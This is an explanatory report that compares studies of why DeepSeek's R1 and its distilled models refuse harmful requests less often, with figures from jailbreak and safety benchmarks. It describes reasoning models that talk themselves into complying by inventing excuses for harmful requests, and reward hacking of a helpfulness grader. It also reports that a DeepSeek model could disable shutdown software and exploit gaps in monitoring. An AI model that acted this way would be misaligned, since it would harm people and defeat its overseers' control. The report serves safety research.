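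R1's unsafe answers tended to be more useful to an attacker. Zhou and colleagues took AIR-Bench questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely and had two automated graders score the answers for helpfulness. The reasoning models scored higher, usually because their answers were more detailed and better organised. In the phishing test, another model rated each attacker's skill from 0 to 5. R1 averaged 2.89 and V3 2.17, and the gap was widest for persuasion, at 3.78 to 2.58. This is a consequence of greater ability, though, and a model can become more dangerous in this way without refusing less often.

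Zhou and colleagues suggested that R1 had received too little safety training and that fine-tuning had damaged Llama 3.3's existing safeguards. They did not conclude that reasoning itself makes models unsafe.

### Why a second study ranked V3 ahead

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also compares V3 with R1, and in its tests V3 was safer overall. The researchers gave each model 200 HarmBench requests without using a jailbreak. HarmBench is the collection Cisco had used. Llama Guard, Meta's model for classifying unsafe content, flagged 30% of R1's responses as harmful and 18% of V3's.

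The percentages in each category imply the following counts:

| Category | Requests | Harmful responses, R1 | Harmful responses, V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 13 | 1 |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 17 | 14 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 20 | 17 |
| Illegal activity | 58 | 7 | 2 |
| General harm | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| Harassment | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 36 |

R1 gave 24 more harmful responses than V3, and half of that difference came from the 28 chemical and biological requests. Without those requests, about 27% of R1's responses and 20% of V3's would have been harmful. The chemical and biological result is alarming, but it is based on very few requests.

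The two studies probably disagree because they used different kinds of requests and graded the responses differently. AIR-Bench covers 314 kinds of risk, many of them outside HarmBench's categories. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o count a response as safe only if it contained nothing that would help with the malicious request. By that standard, 39% of V3's AIR-Bench responses were safe, while Llama Guard passed 82% of V3's HarmBench responses. Tests that differ this much could easily rank two models in a different order. Both studies did find R1 less safe on cyber requests.

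*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found R1 easier to jailbreak than V3, while Zhou and colleagues found it harder. In *Thoughtology*'s test, which used jailbreaks written by R1, R1 gave harmful responses to 72.5% of requests and V3 to 66%. Most attacks succeeded against V3 in both studies, even though it lacked R1's reasoning training, so that training can account for only a small part of the gap between R1 and the safest US models.

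### Models that talk themselves into complying

Zhou and colleagues noticed that R1's thinking usually settled whether it would refuse. If the model considered safety and judged the request unacceptable, it declined. If it never raised the matter, or decided that the request was fine, it answered. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied how such a decision goes wrong when the user has made no attempt at a jailbreak. Their account runs as follows:

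1. A developer takes a model that already refuses harmful requests and trains it to reason about harmless mathematics, science or code.
2. The training makes the model more compliant in general, including towards harmful requests.
3. Given a harmful request, the model often recognises the harm in its chain of thought.
4. It then supplies an excuse that the user never offered, for example that the user must be a researcher or that the question is only hypothetical.
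5. The excuse makes the request seem less harmful to the model, and it answers.

The pattern appeared in nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including two distilled R1 models and others from Microsoft, Nvidia and academic groups. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT requests, while the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. Excuses of this kind appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, which leaves much of the increase unexplained.

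The models could still recognize harmful requests. When asked only to classify the same requests, they labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the model had also correctly stated in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal.

To check steps 2 and 5, Yong and Bach examined the internal activity of s1.1-7B, which its developers had made by fine-tuning a Qwen model on only 1,000 reasoning examples. They identified one pattern associated with complying and another associated with classifying a request as harmful. The compliance signal was strongly negative in the original Qwen model but strongly positive in s1.1-7B before it had generated any text, so some of the damage was present before any chain of thought began.

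They then took 102 cases in which the model had made an excuse and regenerated that sentence until it no longer contained one. The compliance signal rose by 3.1 after an excuse and fell by 0.2 after the replacement. The signal for perceived harm fell by 2.9 after an excuse and barely changed after the replacement. When they artificially strengthened the perceived-harm signal, the model refused more often. This is good evidence that the excuses help cause the harmful answers.

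The headline rates deserve more caution. Yong and Bach scored answers from 1 to 5 and counted a 2 as harmful, though a 2 can mean a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. FAR.AI used the same benchmark with a different scoring system and found that the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 model refused almost every plain request. The distilled models that Yong and Bach tested were about a tenth of that size.

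The damage also took little data to repair. Adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to s1.1-7B's training data cut its harmful-answer rate on StrongREJECT from 80.2% to 4.9% without hurting its mathematics or science scores. The rate on a separate collection of jailbreaks fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. The retrained model still made excuses in about 37% of its safe responses, but it refused anyway. If a repair this small also works on large models, a weakness that remains at release reflects the developer's choices as well as the effects of training for reasoning.

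### Reasoning-induced misalignment

Other researchers have found a smaller and less regular effect. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics and measured how often they then gave harmful responses. They called any increase reasoning-induced misalignment. On average, the rate rose by about 1 percentage point after training on either of two easier datasets and by 5 points after GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems. The change varied widely between models. Mixtral-8x7B's rate rose by 14 points after GSM8K, while a large Qwen3 model's rate didn't change.

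Yan and colleagues then tested whether reasoning caused the increase in harmful responses or whether any fine-tuning on mathematical text would do the same. They built a dataset that kept the same questions but only required the model to copy earlier information. Training on it lowered the harmful-response rate by 0.05 points, while training on the version that required reasoning raised it by 5.27 points.

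The style of reasoning also mattered. Some chains of thought took shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it or following only part of the instructions. All eight models became less safe after training on examples rewritten to contain these habits, but five became safer after training on examples of similar length with the habits removed. A long chain of thought is therefore not harmful in itself, at least in these models. Yan and colleagues also found that mathematical training changed the neurons most important for refusing more than it changed comparison neurons, which is the kind of side effect the explanation requires. In a separate test, turning on thinking mode made Qwen3 models less safe without any retraining.

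The effect is not universal, but *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) reports it in two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on 10,000 worked examples of reasoning. The share of 300 harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% at 3 billion parameters and from 13.3% to 25.3% at 7 billion. As in Yong and Bach's study, the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A simple classifier could separate the two with 98% accuracy from the models' internal activity, but a second classifier could no longer predict from the same activity whether the model would refuse.

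Zhu and colleagues suggest that improving a model's reasoning makes it slightly less safe because correct reasoning and refusal move its internal activity in slightly opposed directions. They estimated the cosine similarity between the two directions at about −0.13, where −1 would mean directly opposed and 0 unrelated. Penalising movement away from the refusal direction during training restored safety and kept the reasoning scores.

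They couldn't reproduce the effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, in similar-sized models from Google and Mistral, or in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a different mathematics dataset. This is partly because they counted the effect only when safety fell while reasoning held steady or improved, and reasoning got worse in several of these runs. Even so, an effect that appears inconsistently in small models is a weak basis for inferring what happened in one with 671 billion parameters.

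### OpenAI's reasoning models resisted best

The most obvious objection is that OpenAI also trains its models to reason. It used reinforcement learning to train the o1 family to perform complex reasoning and think before answering, according to its *o1 system card* (2024). Yet o1-preview had the lowest attack success rate in Cisco's test, and o3-mini was the safest model on every set of harmful tasks that Zhou and colleagues used. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't have to leave it with weak safeguards.

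OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that uses a model's chain of thought to make it safer. The company first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model prompts along with the relevant safety rules and collects chains of thought that refer to those rules. Next, it removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the results, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. A final round of reinforcement learning uses a reward model that is given the rules.

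OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. However, Zhou and colleagues found that o3-mini was slightly worse than DeepSeek's models at answering harmless questions that sound suspicious. It fully answered 92.8% of a set of these questions, compared with 96% for R1 and 98% for V3.

These results show that a developer can make a reasoning model safe, but they don't rule out damage from reasoning training along the way. OpenAI's first stage might weaken refusals, and its later stages might more than make up for it. A safety score for the model between those stages would help test this, but the announcement compares only finished models. Zhou and colleagues also note that outsiders can't see all the safety mechanisms around a proprietary model, so some of o3-mini's lead may have come from something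 other than its training.

Copying the method doesn't guarantee OpenAI's results either. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used reasoning models, most of them distilled R1 models, to teach safety reasoning to models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The trained models learned to reason about safety but kept some of their earlier unsafe behaviour, even after a further round of reinforcement learning. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer got safe ones more than half the time, so whether a model refused depended partly on chance.

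### Rewards or worked examples

Most of the experiments that support this explanation taught models to reason with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples. Yong and Bach list only two of their nine models as trained with reinforcement learning alone, and one of those started from a distilled R1 model. Cho and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and about 1,400 harmful requests.

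On average, rewards for correct answers lowered the harmful-response rate by 3 percentage points, while fine-tuning on reasoning examples raised it by about 25. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning with such rewards preserves safety. If that is right, R1's mathematics and coding rewards did little to weaken its safeguards.

The average flatters reinforcement learning somewhat. It includes versions of a mathematics model that responded harmfully to 63% of the requests in the largest dataset before the extra training. That model had few safeguards to lose, and its improvement pulls the average down. The four 32-billion-parameter models give a fairer comparison because they share a starting point that already refused most requests:

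| Model | Training for reasoning | Harmful responses to 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None (starting point) | 9.9% |
| Cho and colleagues' version | Rewards for correct answers | 15.7% |
| OpenThinker-32B | Worked examples | 27.5% |
| s1.1-32B | Worked examples | 50.3% |

Here reinforcement learning weakened the safeguards somewhat, but far less than imitation did. On four smaller sets of requests, the rate for the model trained with reinforcement learning rose or fell by no more than 2.5 points. Cho and colleagues also stopped training early, so their result may not hold for a run as long as the one that produced R1-Zero.

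### What R1 had to lose

Most of these experiments start with a finished model and train it further, although Cho and colleagues also studied some reinforcement learning that started from base models. DeepSeek also built R1 from a base model, V3-Base, which had not been trained to refuse requests. The first rounds of reasoning training therefore had no trained safeguards to weaken.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* notes that after the cold start and the main round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the 800,000 samples. The intermediate model contributed about 600,000 worked examples of reasoning, but DeepSeek discarded its parameters. The released R1 weights therefore never went through the long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. They went through supervised fine-tuning, mostly on reasoning, and then the short final round of reinforcement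 learning.

Taken literally, the claim that reasoning training weakened R1's safeguards doesn't match how DeepSeek made the model. A modified version is still plausible, in which R1's refusals never became strong because only a small part of its training taught it to refuse, while the rest taught it to work through whatever problem it received. That would fit R1's poor results on cyber tasks, but it depends as much on the small amount of safety training as on the large amount of reasoning training. The literal version fits R1-70b better, because Llama 3.3 already had safeguards when DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs.

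## The view that distillation removed safety behaviour

DeepSeek made R1-70b through distillation, by training Llama 3.3 to imitate worked examples. Its lower safety scores fit the broader view that a model that learns from another model picks up its skills but not its habit of refusing. People use this view to make two separate claims about DeepSeek. One is that the distilled R1 models lost refusals that the original Llama and Qwen models had. The other is that DeepSeek trained its own large models on answers from US models, and that they gained the US models' abilities without their safeguards. The two claims involve different teacher and student models, so evidence for one doesn't support the other.

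### Why harmless training can erode refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make the training examples more probable. If every example is a solved mathematics problem, nothing in the training rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. It will keep refusing them only if the parameters that refusal depends on happen to stay roughly the same.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Native Safety Travel?* why this often goes wrong. Developers usually train a model to be safe after pretraining, using a fairly small dataset and a short training run that changes the parameters only modestly. The model may learn safe behaviour only superficially, and later training on an unrelated task can overwrite it.

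They gave SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, safety training and then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The success rate of attacks on it, averaged over four benchmarks, rose by 11.6 percentage points. A sister model, SafeLM-1.7B, largely kept its safety under the same treatment. Its developers had rewritten risky documents in its pretraining text as safer explanations or as refusals, so its training included examples of safe behaviour throughout.

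### The safety tax

A larger experiment used models closer to DeepSeek's. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen-32B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, with three reasoning models of the same size that other developers had built from Qwen models. They asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers.

They then tried to repair the reasoning models with 1,000 safety examples. One set, DirectRefusal, paired each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of thinking and a flat refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long chains of thought.

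| Model | Harmful answers | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | not tested | not tested |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The most striking increase, from 16.7% to 60.4%, was in s1.1-32B, which is not a DeepSeek model. Cho and colleagues found a similar rise for the same pair of models. DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers about half the time and LIMO-32B less than a third of the time, so the damage varied greatly with the training examples.

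The safety training also weakened the models' reasoning. On average across three mathematics and science tests, s1.1-32B scored 63.4% before the safety training, 56.3% after SafeChain and 32.5% after DirectRefusal. The original Qwen chat model scored 40.8%, so DirectRefusal erased all of the gain from reasoning training. DeepSeek's model fell from 55.6% to 40.4% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, after DirectRefusal. It lost only about a point after SafeChain, but SafeChain improved its safety much less. Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax.

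The loss of reasoning ability from safety training may depend on the training method. Huang and colleagues trained on safety examples alone, for five passes. Yong and Bach found no such loss when they added 50 safety examples to a reasoning dataset. A third group, at the state-owned telecom operator China Unicom, trained models on a mix of about 50,000 safety and reasoning examples, and the models kept most of their ability.

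### Which distilled models had refusals to lose

Huang and colleagues treat Qwen-32B-Instruct as the starting point for all three reasoning models, which is wrong for DeepSeek's model. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the starting model for each distilled version. Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama version started from an Instruct model, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. The other five started from base models without that training.

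Qwen-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B were therefore trained from the same base model, as V3 and R1 were. Alibaba gave the first its own chat and safety training, and DeepSeek trained the second on its reasoning examples. The 34-point gap between them shows that DeepSeek's training produced fewer refusals than Alibaba's, but not that distillation removed any. The same problem affects the two small distilled R1 models in Yong and Bach's study, because the study's explanation assumes a model that already refuses harmful requests.

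In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, the China Unicom group (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested all six distilled models in Chinese and compared each with an Instruct model of the same size and family. They asked risky questions about discrimination and violations of values, a category that includes the promotion of violence and ethnic hatred. They counted refusals and harmful answers separately because a model can also give a cautious answer that is neither.

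| Distilled model | DeepSeek started from | Refusals, Instruct → distilled | Harmful answers, Instruct → distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Base model | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | Base model | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | Base model | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | Base model | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | Base model | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0% → 0.9% |
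| Llama 70B | Instruct model | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

On average, the distilled models refused slightly less often (59.4% against 60.7%) but gave fewer harmful answers (3.1% against 5.6%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation generally degraded safety, partly because the share of responses that gave responsible guidance fell from 55.6% to 50.7%. Accuracy on their multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content also fell, by about 2 points. These losses are small compared with those in *Safety Tax*.

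Only the last row of the table is a real before-and-after comparison, and there the distilled model refused more often and did less harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese text and that DeepSeek's examples made up for it. But the distilled model refused fewer questions about discrimination (19.8%, down from 25.9%). Zhou and colleagues tested in English and found R1-70b less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four of their sets of harmful tasks. The claim that distillation removed refusals therefore rests on one suitable pair of models, and the result depends on the language and the kind of harm.

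### Why the students' losses cannot explain R1

Even if the distilled models consistently lost a large amount of safety behaviour, that would not explain R1's own failures, because R1 was their teacher. This rules out distillation, in Cisco's sense of the word, as one of the possible causes Cisco listed.

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 and its distilled models on the same collection of about 800,000 samples, which may explain why they were all weak on safety tests. An intermediate version of R1 had written the reasoning samples, so the distilled models learned from an unfinished R1.

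The company's breakdown of those samples has five categories, and none of them is safety:

| Category | Samples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

Any refusals in the training data were probably in the general category, which holds 22% of the samples but only about 6% of the tokens, because its samples are short. R1 then had a brief round of safety rewards, while the distilled models had no reinforcement learning. On this reading, the distilled models were weak because their training contained little about refusing, and R1 was weak for much the same reason. The cause would be DeepSeek's choice of data rather than distillation.

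### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

The other claim is that DeepSeek's model was the student, trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. OpenAI began raising this claim privately soon after R1 came out in January 2025, when it and Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI data without permission. OpenAI went further in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), it told the committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically.

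Anthropic published more detail eleven days later. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accuses DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of these, or about 1%. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers at the company, and that they used Claude in several ways:

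- They asked it to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces chain-of-thought training data.
- They had it grade answers against a rubric, so that it served as a reward model for reinforcement learning.
- They had it write replacements for politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship.

150,000 exchanges are negligible compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3-Base's pretraining. They could matter a lot in fine-tuning, since R1's main collection had only about 800,000 samples. But Anthropic gives no dates for DeepSeek's exchanges and doesn't name a model that DeepSeek trained on them. OpenAI's memo describes continuing efforts to train R1's successor. Neither company has shown publicly that its outputs went into the R1 that Cisco and CAISI tested.

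OpenAI told the committee that safeguards are often lost when a developer copies another model's capabilities, and that this makes misuse in biology and chemistry easier. Anthropic wrote that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the original's protections, but offered no experiment to support this. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, argues more conditionally in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the risk of misuse rises if someone copies a model's core capabilities without the matching safety measures.

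Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a stronger accusation in a 2026 memo covered by ASIS International, a security industry association. He wrote that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols. If that happened, the protections would be missing because a developer chose to remove them, and distillation would only have provided the opportunity.

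Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, gave a more measured assessment in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She called the evidence that Chinese companies distil US models strong, but said public information doesn't show how much they gain from it, and that it is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. She was discussing capability, and a link between distillation and weak safeguards needs its own evidence.

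OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest here, because DeepSeek gives away models that compete with their paid ones. By July 2026 their campaign had led Trump administration officials to threaten sanctions on Chinese companies, as reported in Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*.

### DeepSeek's account of its data

A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* states that DeepSeek trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It adds that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have absorbed knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek says that in the final phase of pretraining it used only data crawled from the web and did not deliberately include OpenAI's outputs.

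This plausibly explains how traces of ChatGPT could turn up in a DeepSeek model without any secret collection, but it covers only pretraining. Anthropic's allegation concerns the kind of data a developer uses after that. DeepSeek names its own models and human annotators as the main sources for R1's later training, but it also reused fine-tuning data from V3 and does not trace all of that data to its source. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave the company no credit for disclosing how it acquired its data, partly because it had not fully explained what it added between V3 and R1. DeepSeek's statement and the US allegations could therefore both be true.

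### Whether refusals would be copied too

If DeepSeek did train on answers from Claude or ChatGPT, whether it also copied their refusals would depend on what it asked them. A model that imitates examples learns whatever is in them, and mathematics problems rarely draw refusals. Keeping only correct answers, as DeepSeek did when it collected reasoning samples from its own model, would discard any refusals that did appear. The resulting model would have the teacher's skill but few of its safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic warn.

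A teacher model can also grade the student's answers, in which case the student may never see the teacher's text. A Reuters report in The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, defines distillation as having an established model judge a newer model's answers. If Claude graded solutions to coding problems, DeepSeek's model would learn what kind of code Claude rates highly and nothing about which requests Claude refuses.

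A developer who wanted the refusals could easily collect enough of them. Huang and colleagues cut s1.1-32B's rate of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8% with 1,000 examples and about ten minutes on eight high-end chips, although the model then reasoned badly. But a student model can't acquire the filters around a hosted service by imitation, because they are separate from the teacher's answers. Even a perfect copy of GPT-4o would have failed on most of the requests in Cisco's test, as GPT-4o itself did.

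Experiments in which one model teaches another to be safe have had mixed results. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, trained small reasoning models on several sets of safety examples. SafeChain's examples came from R1-70b, and STAR-1's from a larger teacher that followed written safety policies. For their own method, Lee and colleagues had each model write its own examples after telling it that the harmful requests were harmful and that it should refuse. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, where the first three columns give the rate of harmful responses:

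| Training examples | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 36.1% | 51.1% | 64.9% |
| SafeChain | 47.3% | 57.5% | 43.9% | 60.9% |
| STAR-1 | 37.4% | 7.7% | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| The model's own | 28.7% | 9.6% | 29.2% | 64.4% |

SafeChain was designed to teach safety, but it made the model safer on two tests and much less safe on StrongREJECT. STAR-1 made the model considerably safer without weakening its reasoning, so a model can learn a teacher's refusals if the examples are good enough. The last row suggests that this model had kept the ability to refuse but wasn't using it. If the distilled R1 models are similar, distillation did not fully remove that ability from those that once had it.

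Shang and colleagues found a more reliable way to pass safety on, called on-policy distillation. In ordinary, off-policy distillation, the student studies responses that the teacher wrote. In the on-policy version, the student writes the response, and the teacher corrects it token by token. At each position the training compares the student's probability *p* for every candidate token with the teacher's probability *q*:

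penalty = sum over candidate tokens of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Suppose the only two possible continuations are beginning to comply and beginning to refuse. The student gives complying a probability of 80% and refusing 20%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The penalty is about 1.36. It falls to 0.51 if the student moves to 50% each, and to zero if it matches the teacher. The penalty corrects the student at the points where its own answers start to go wrong, which the teacher's answers might never reach.

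The teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, and the student was the ordinary SmolLM2-1.7B, which also received conventional safety training. Later fine-tuning on GSM8K raised the student's attack success rate by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 points for the version that had only conventional safety training. The student averaged 48.2% on tests of general ability, while its teacher averaged 27.4%. The same teacher also improved larger Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

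This shows that distillation can transfer safety from one model to another, so it doesn't inherently remove it. But Shang and colleagues found that this required both a teacher that had learned safety during pretraining and correction of the student's own responses. The correction uses the teacher's probabilities, and a company that collects answers from a closed model normally gets little more than the text. DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude to write out reasoning would have been closer to off-policy distillation. Shang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which off-policy distillation from a safe teacher could make the student less safe. Those studies give the US companies' argument some experimental support, though they used models far smaller than R1.

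## The view that DeepSeek put little effort into misuse safeguards

On this view, DeepSeek could have trained R1 to refuse more reliably but concentrated on capability and cost instead. Any damage from reasoning training or distillation would matter mainly because DeepSeek didn't repair it.

People with opposite opinions of DeepSeek hold this view. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* and Zhou and colleagues both partly attribute R1's results to too little safety training. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the open-model developer Eric Hartford called CAISI's 2025 evaluation a political "hit piece", but he accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-tuned US ones. He wrote that DeepSeek had spent less on safety training, which he called "a resource issue". Hartford makes what he calls uncensored models, so he has less reason than most to see a lack of refusals as a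 fault.

It may be hard to tell from test scores alone whether a company couldn't afford safety training or didn't prioritise it. DeepSeek's own account of R1's training helps to distinguish between these explanations.

### The safety training DeepSeek reports

DeepSeek did train R1 to be safe. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company collected 106,000 prompts, each with a model-written response labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It used this data to train a grader, the safety reward model, which had the same architecture as R1 plus an extra output for the score. The grader scored R1's chain of thought as well as its final answer, which was sensible because R1 shows users its thinking. The helpfulness grader was trained on fewer examples (66,000 pairs of answers) and scored only the final answer.

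The safety dataset was therefore fairly large, but R1 had little training time to learn from the grader. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had about 12,000 questions meant to test harmlessness, which made up about 7% or 8% of the collection. It also had at least 80,000 questions on mathematics, code, science and logic, and 66,000 general ones.

The safety grader was active only in the last 400 steps. If DeepSeek kept the earlier stage's batch of 32 questions per step, those steps had room for:

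400 steps × 32 questions = 12,800 questions

The safety questions shared that space with all the other kinds. If DeepSeek sampled each kind in proportion to its size, it trained R1 on about 1,000 safety questions, with several attempts at each. The company doesn't report the actual mix, and the number could easily be twice as high.

DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps because of reward hacking, but the example in its paper involves the helpfulness grader, whose scores rose as the model got worse at competitive programming problems. The example doesn't show that more training against the safety grader alone would have done the same harm. DeepSeek also accepted a slight loss in coding performance to keep R1's chain of thought in one language, which shows it was willing to give up some ability for a feature it valued.

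### What the $294,000 covers

DeepSeek puts the cost of turning V3-Base into R1 at $294,000. The figure covers 147,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Item | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

It leaves out the training of V3-Base, the salaries of researchers and annotators, and the trial runs on a smaller model. It also doesn't list safety separately, so it doesn't show how much DeepSeek spent on safeguards.

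The figure suggests that computing time wasn't the obstacle. The 400 steps with the safety grader were only part of the $82,000 item, so doubling them would probably have cost less than another $82,000. If DeepSeek lacked the resources for safety work, as Hartford claims, it was more likely short of skilled staff or time before the release.

### Disclosure and outside ratings

The safety section of *DeepSeek-R1* compares the model with rivals using scores that DeepSeek collected in April 2025, three months after R1's release, so it can't show what the company tested before releasing the weights.

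Outsiders also know little about how the company made its safety labels. In its December 2025 transparency index, Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek 4 points on the first 15 indicators, which cover training data. The company earned them for explaining where its synthetic data came from, what that data was for, and how and why it filtered its other data. It scored no points on the indicators for its sources of new human-made data, the instructions it gave annotators, or their working conditions.

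DeepSeek has said publicly that it screens training data for hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible infringement, but its list doesn't include weapons or hacking.

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave DeepSeek an F, down from a D in the previous one. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
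|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

These grades fit the view that DeepSeek gave safety a low priority. Two other Chinese companies scored higher, which suggests that being based in China isn't the whole explanation. But the index also covers governance and information sharing, so a company that tested its models thoroughly in private could still score badly. The grades are better evidence of how DeepSeek manages risk in public than of how much safety training its models received.

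### A known weakness in V4-Pro

The public V3.2 jailbreak that still worked on V4-Pro is more direct evidence. V3.2 came out almost five months before the V4 preview, but Struppek and colleagues don't date the original post, so it isn't clear how long DeepSeek had to respond. They point out that nobody can patch weights that others have already downloaded, so developers need to fix known weaknesses before release.

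DeepSeek may have tried and failed to block this jailbreak, but a routine check of public jailbreaks would have shown that it still worked. V4-Pro refused every plain request, so DeepSeek had clearly trained it to refuse, but the company seems to have put far less work into making those refusals withstand attacks.

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese AI safety group had found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. The model could still disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

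Concordia AI published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* in November 2026, 15 weeks after V4-Pro's general release. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, and its fee didn't depend on the results. DeepSeek's risk policy followed in December, almost two years after R1.

If DeepSeek's models improved once the company paid more attention to safety, that would support this view. The October report suggests that this happened, but DeepSeek also changed its models in many other ways between versions.

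### Repairing the distilled models

Other groups have tried to add the missing safeguards. If a small amount of extra training makes the models much safer with little loss of ability, DeepSeek could presumably have done the same.

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used R1 to generate safety training data for five of its distilled models. R1 often recognised harmful requests but answered anyway, so they gave it harmful prompts with an instruction to refuse whenever it found a clear risk. They kept only the responses that contained an explicit refusal, which left 10,000 examples from plain requests and 5,000 from jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned the distilled models on these 15,000 examples in a single pass.

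The harm score in the table runs from 0 to 1, and lower is safer. PAIR is an automated jailbreak. The reasoning score averages the paper's four mathematics, science and coding tests. The last column shows how often the model fully answered harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harm score, plain requests | Harm score under PAIR | Reasoning score | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
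| 1.5B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 40.8 → 38.8 | 78.4% → 18.4% |
| 7B | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.11 | 59.5 → 58.5 | 90.0% → 9.6% |
| 8B | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.25 | 55.4 → 54.6 | 90.8% → 56.8% |
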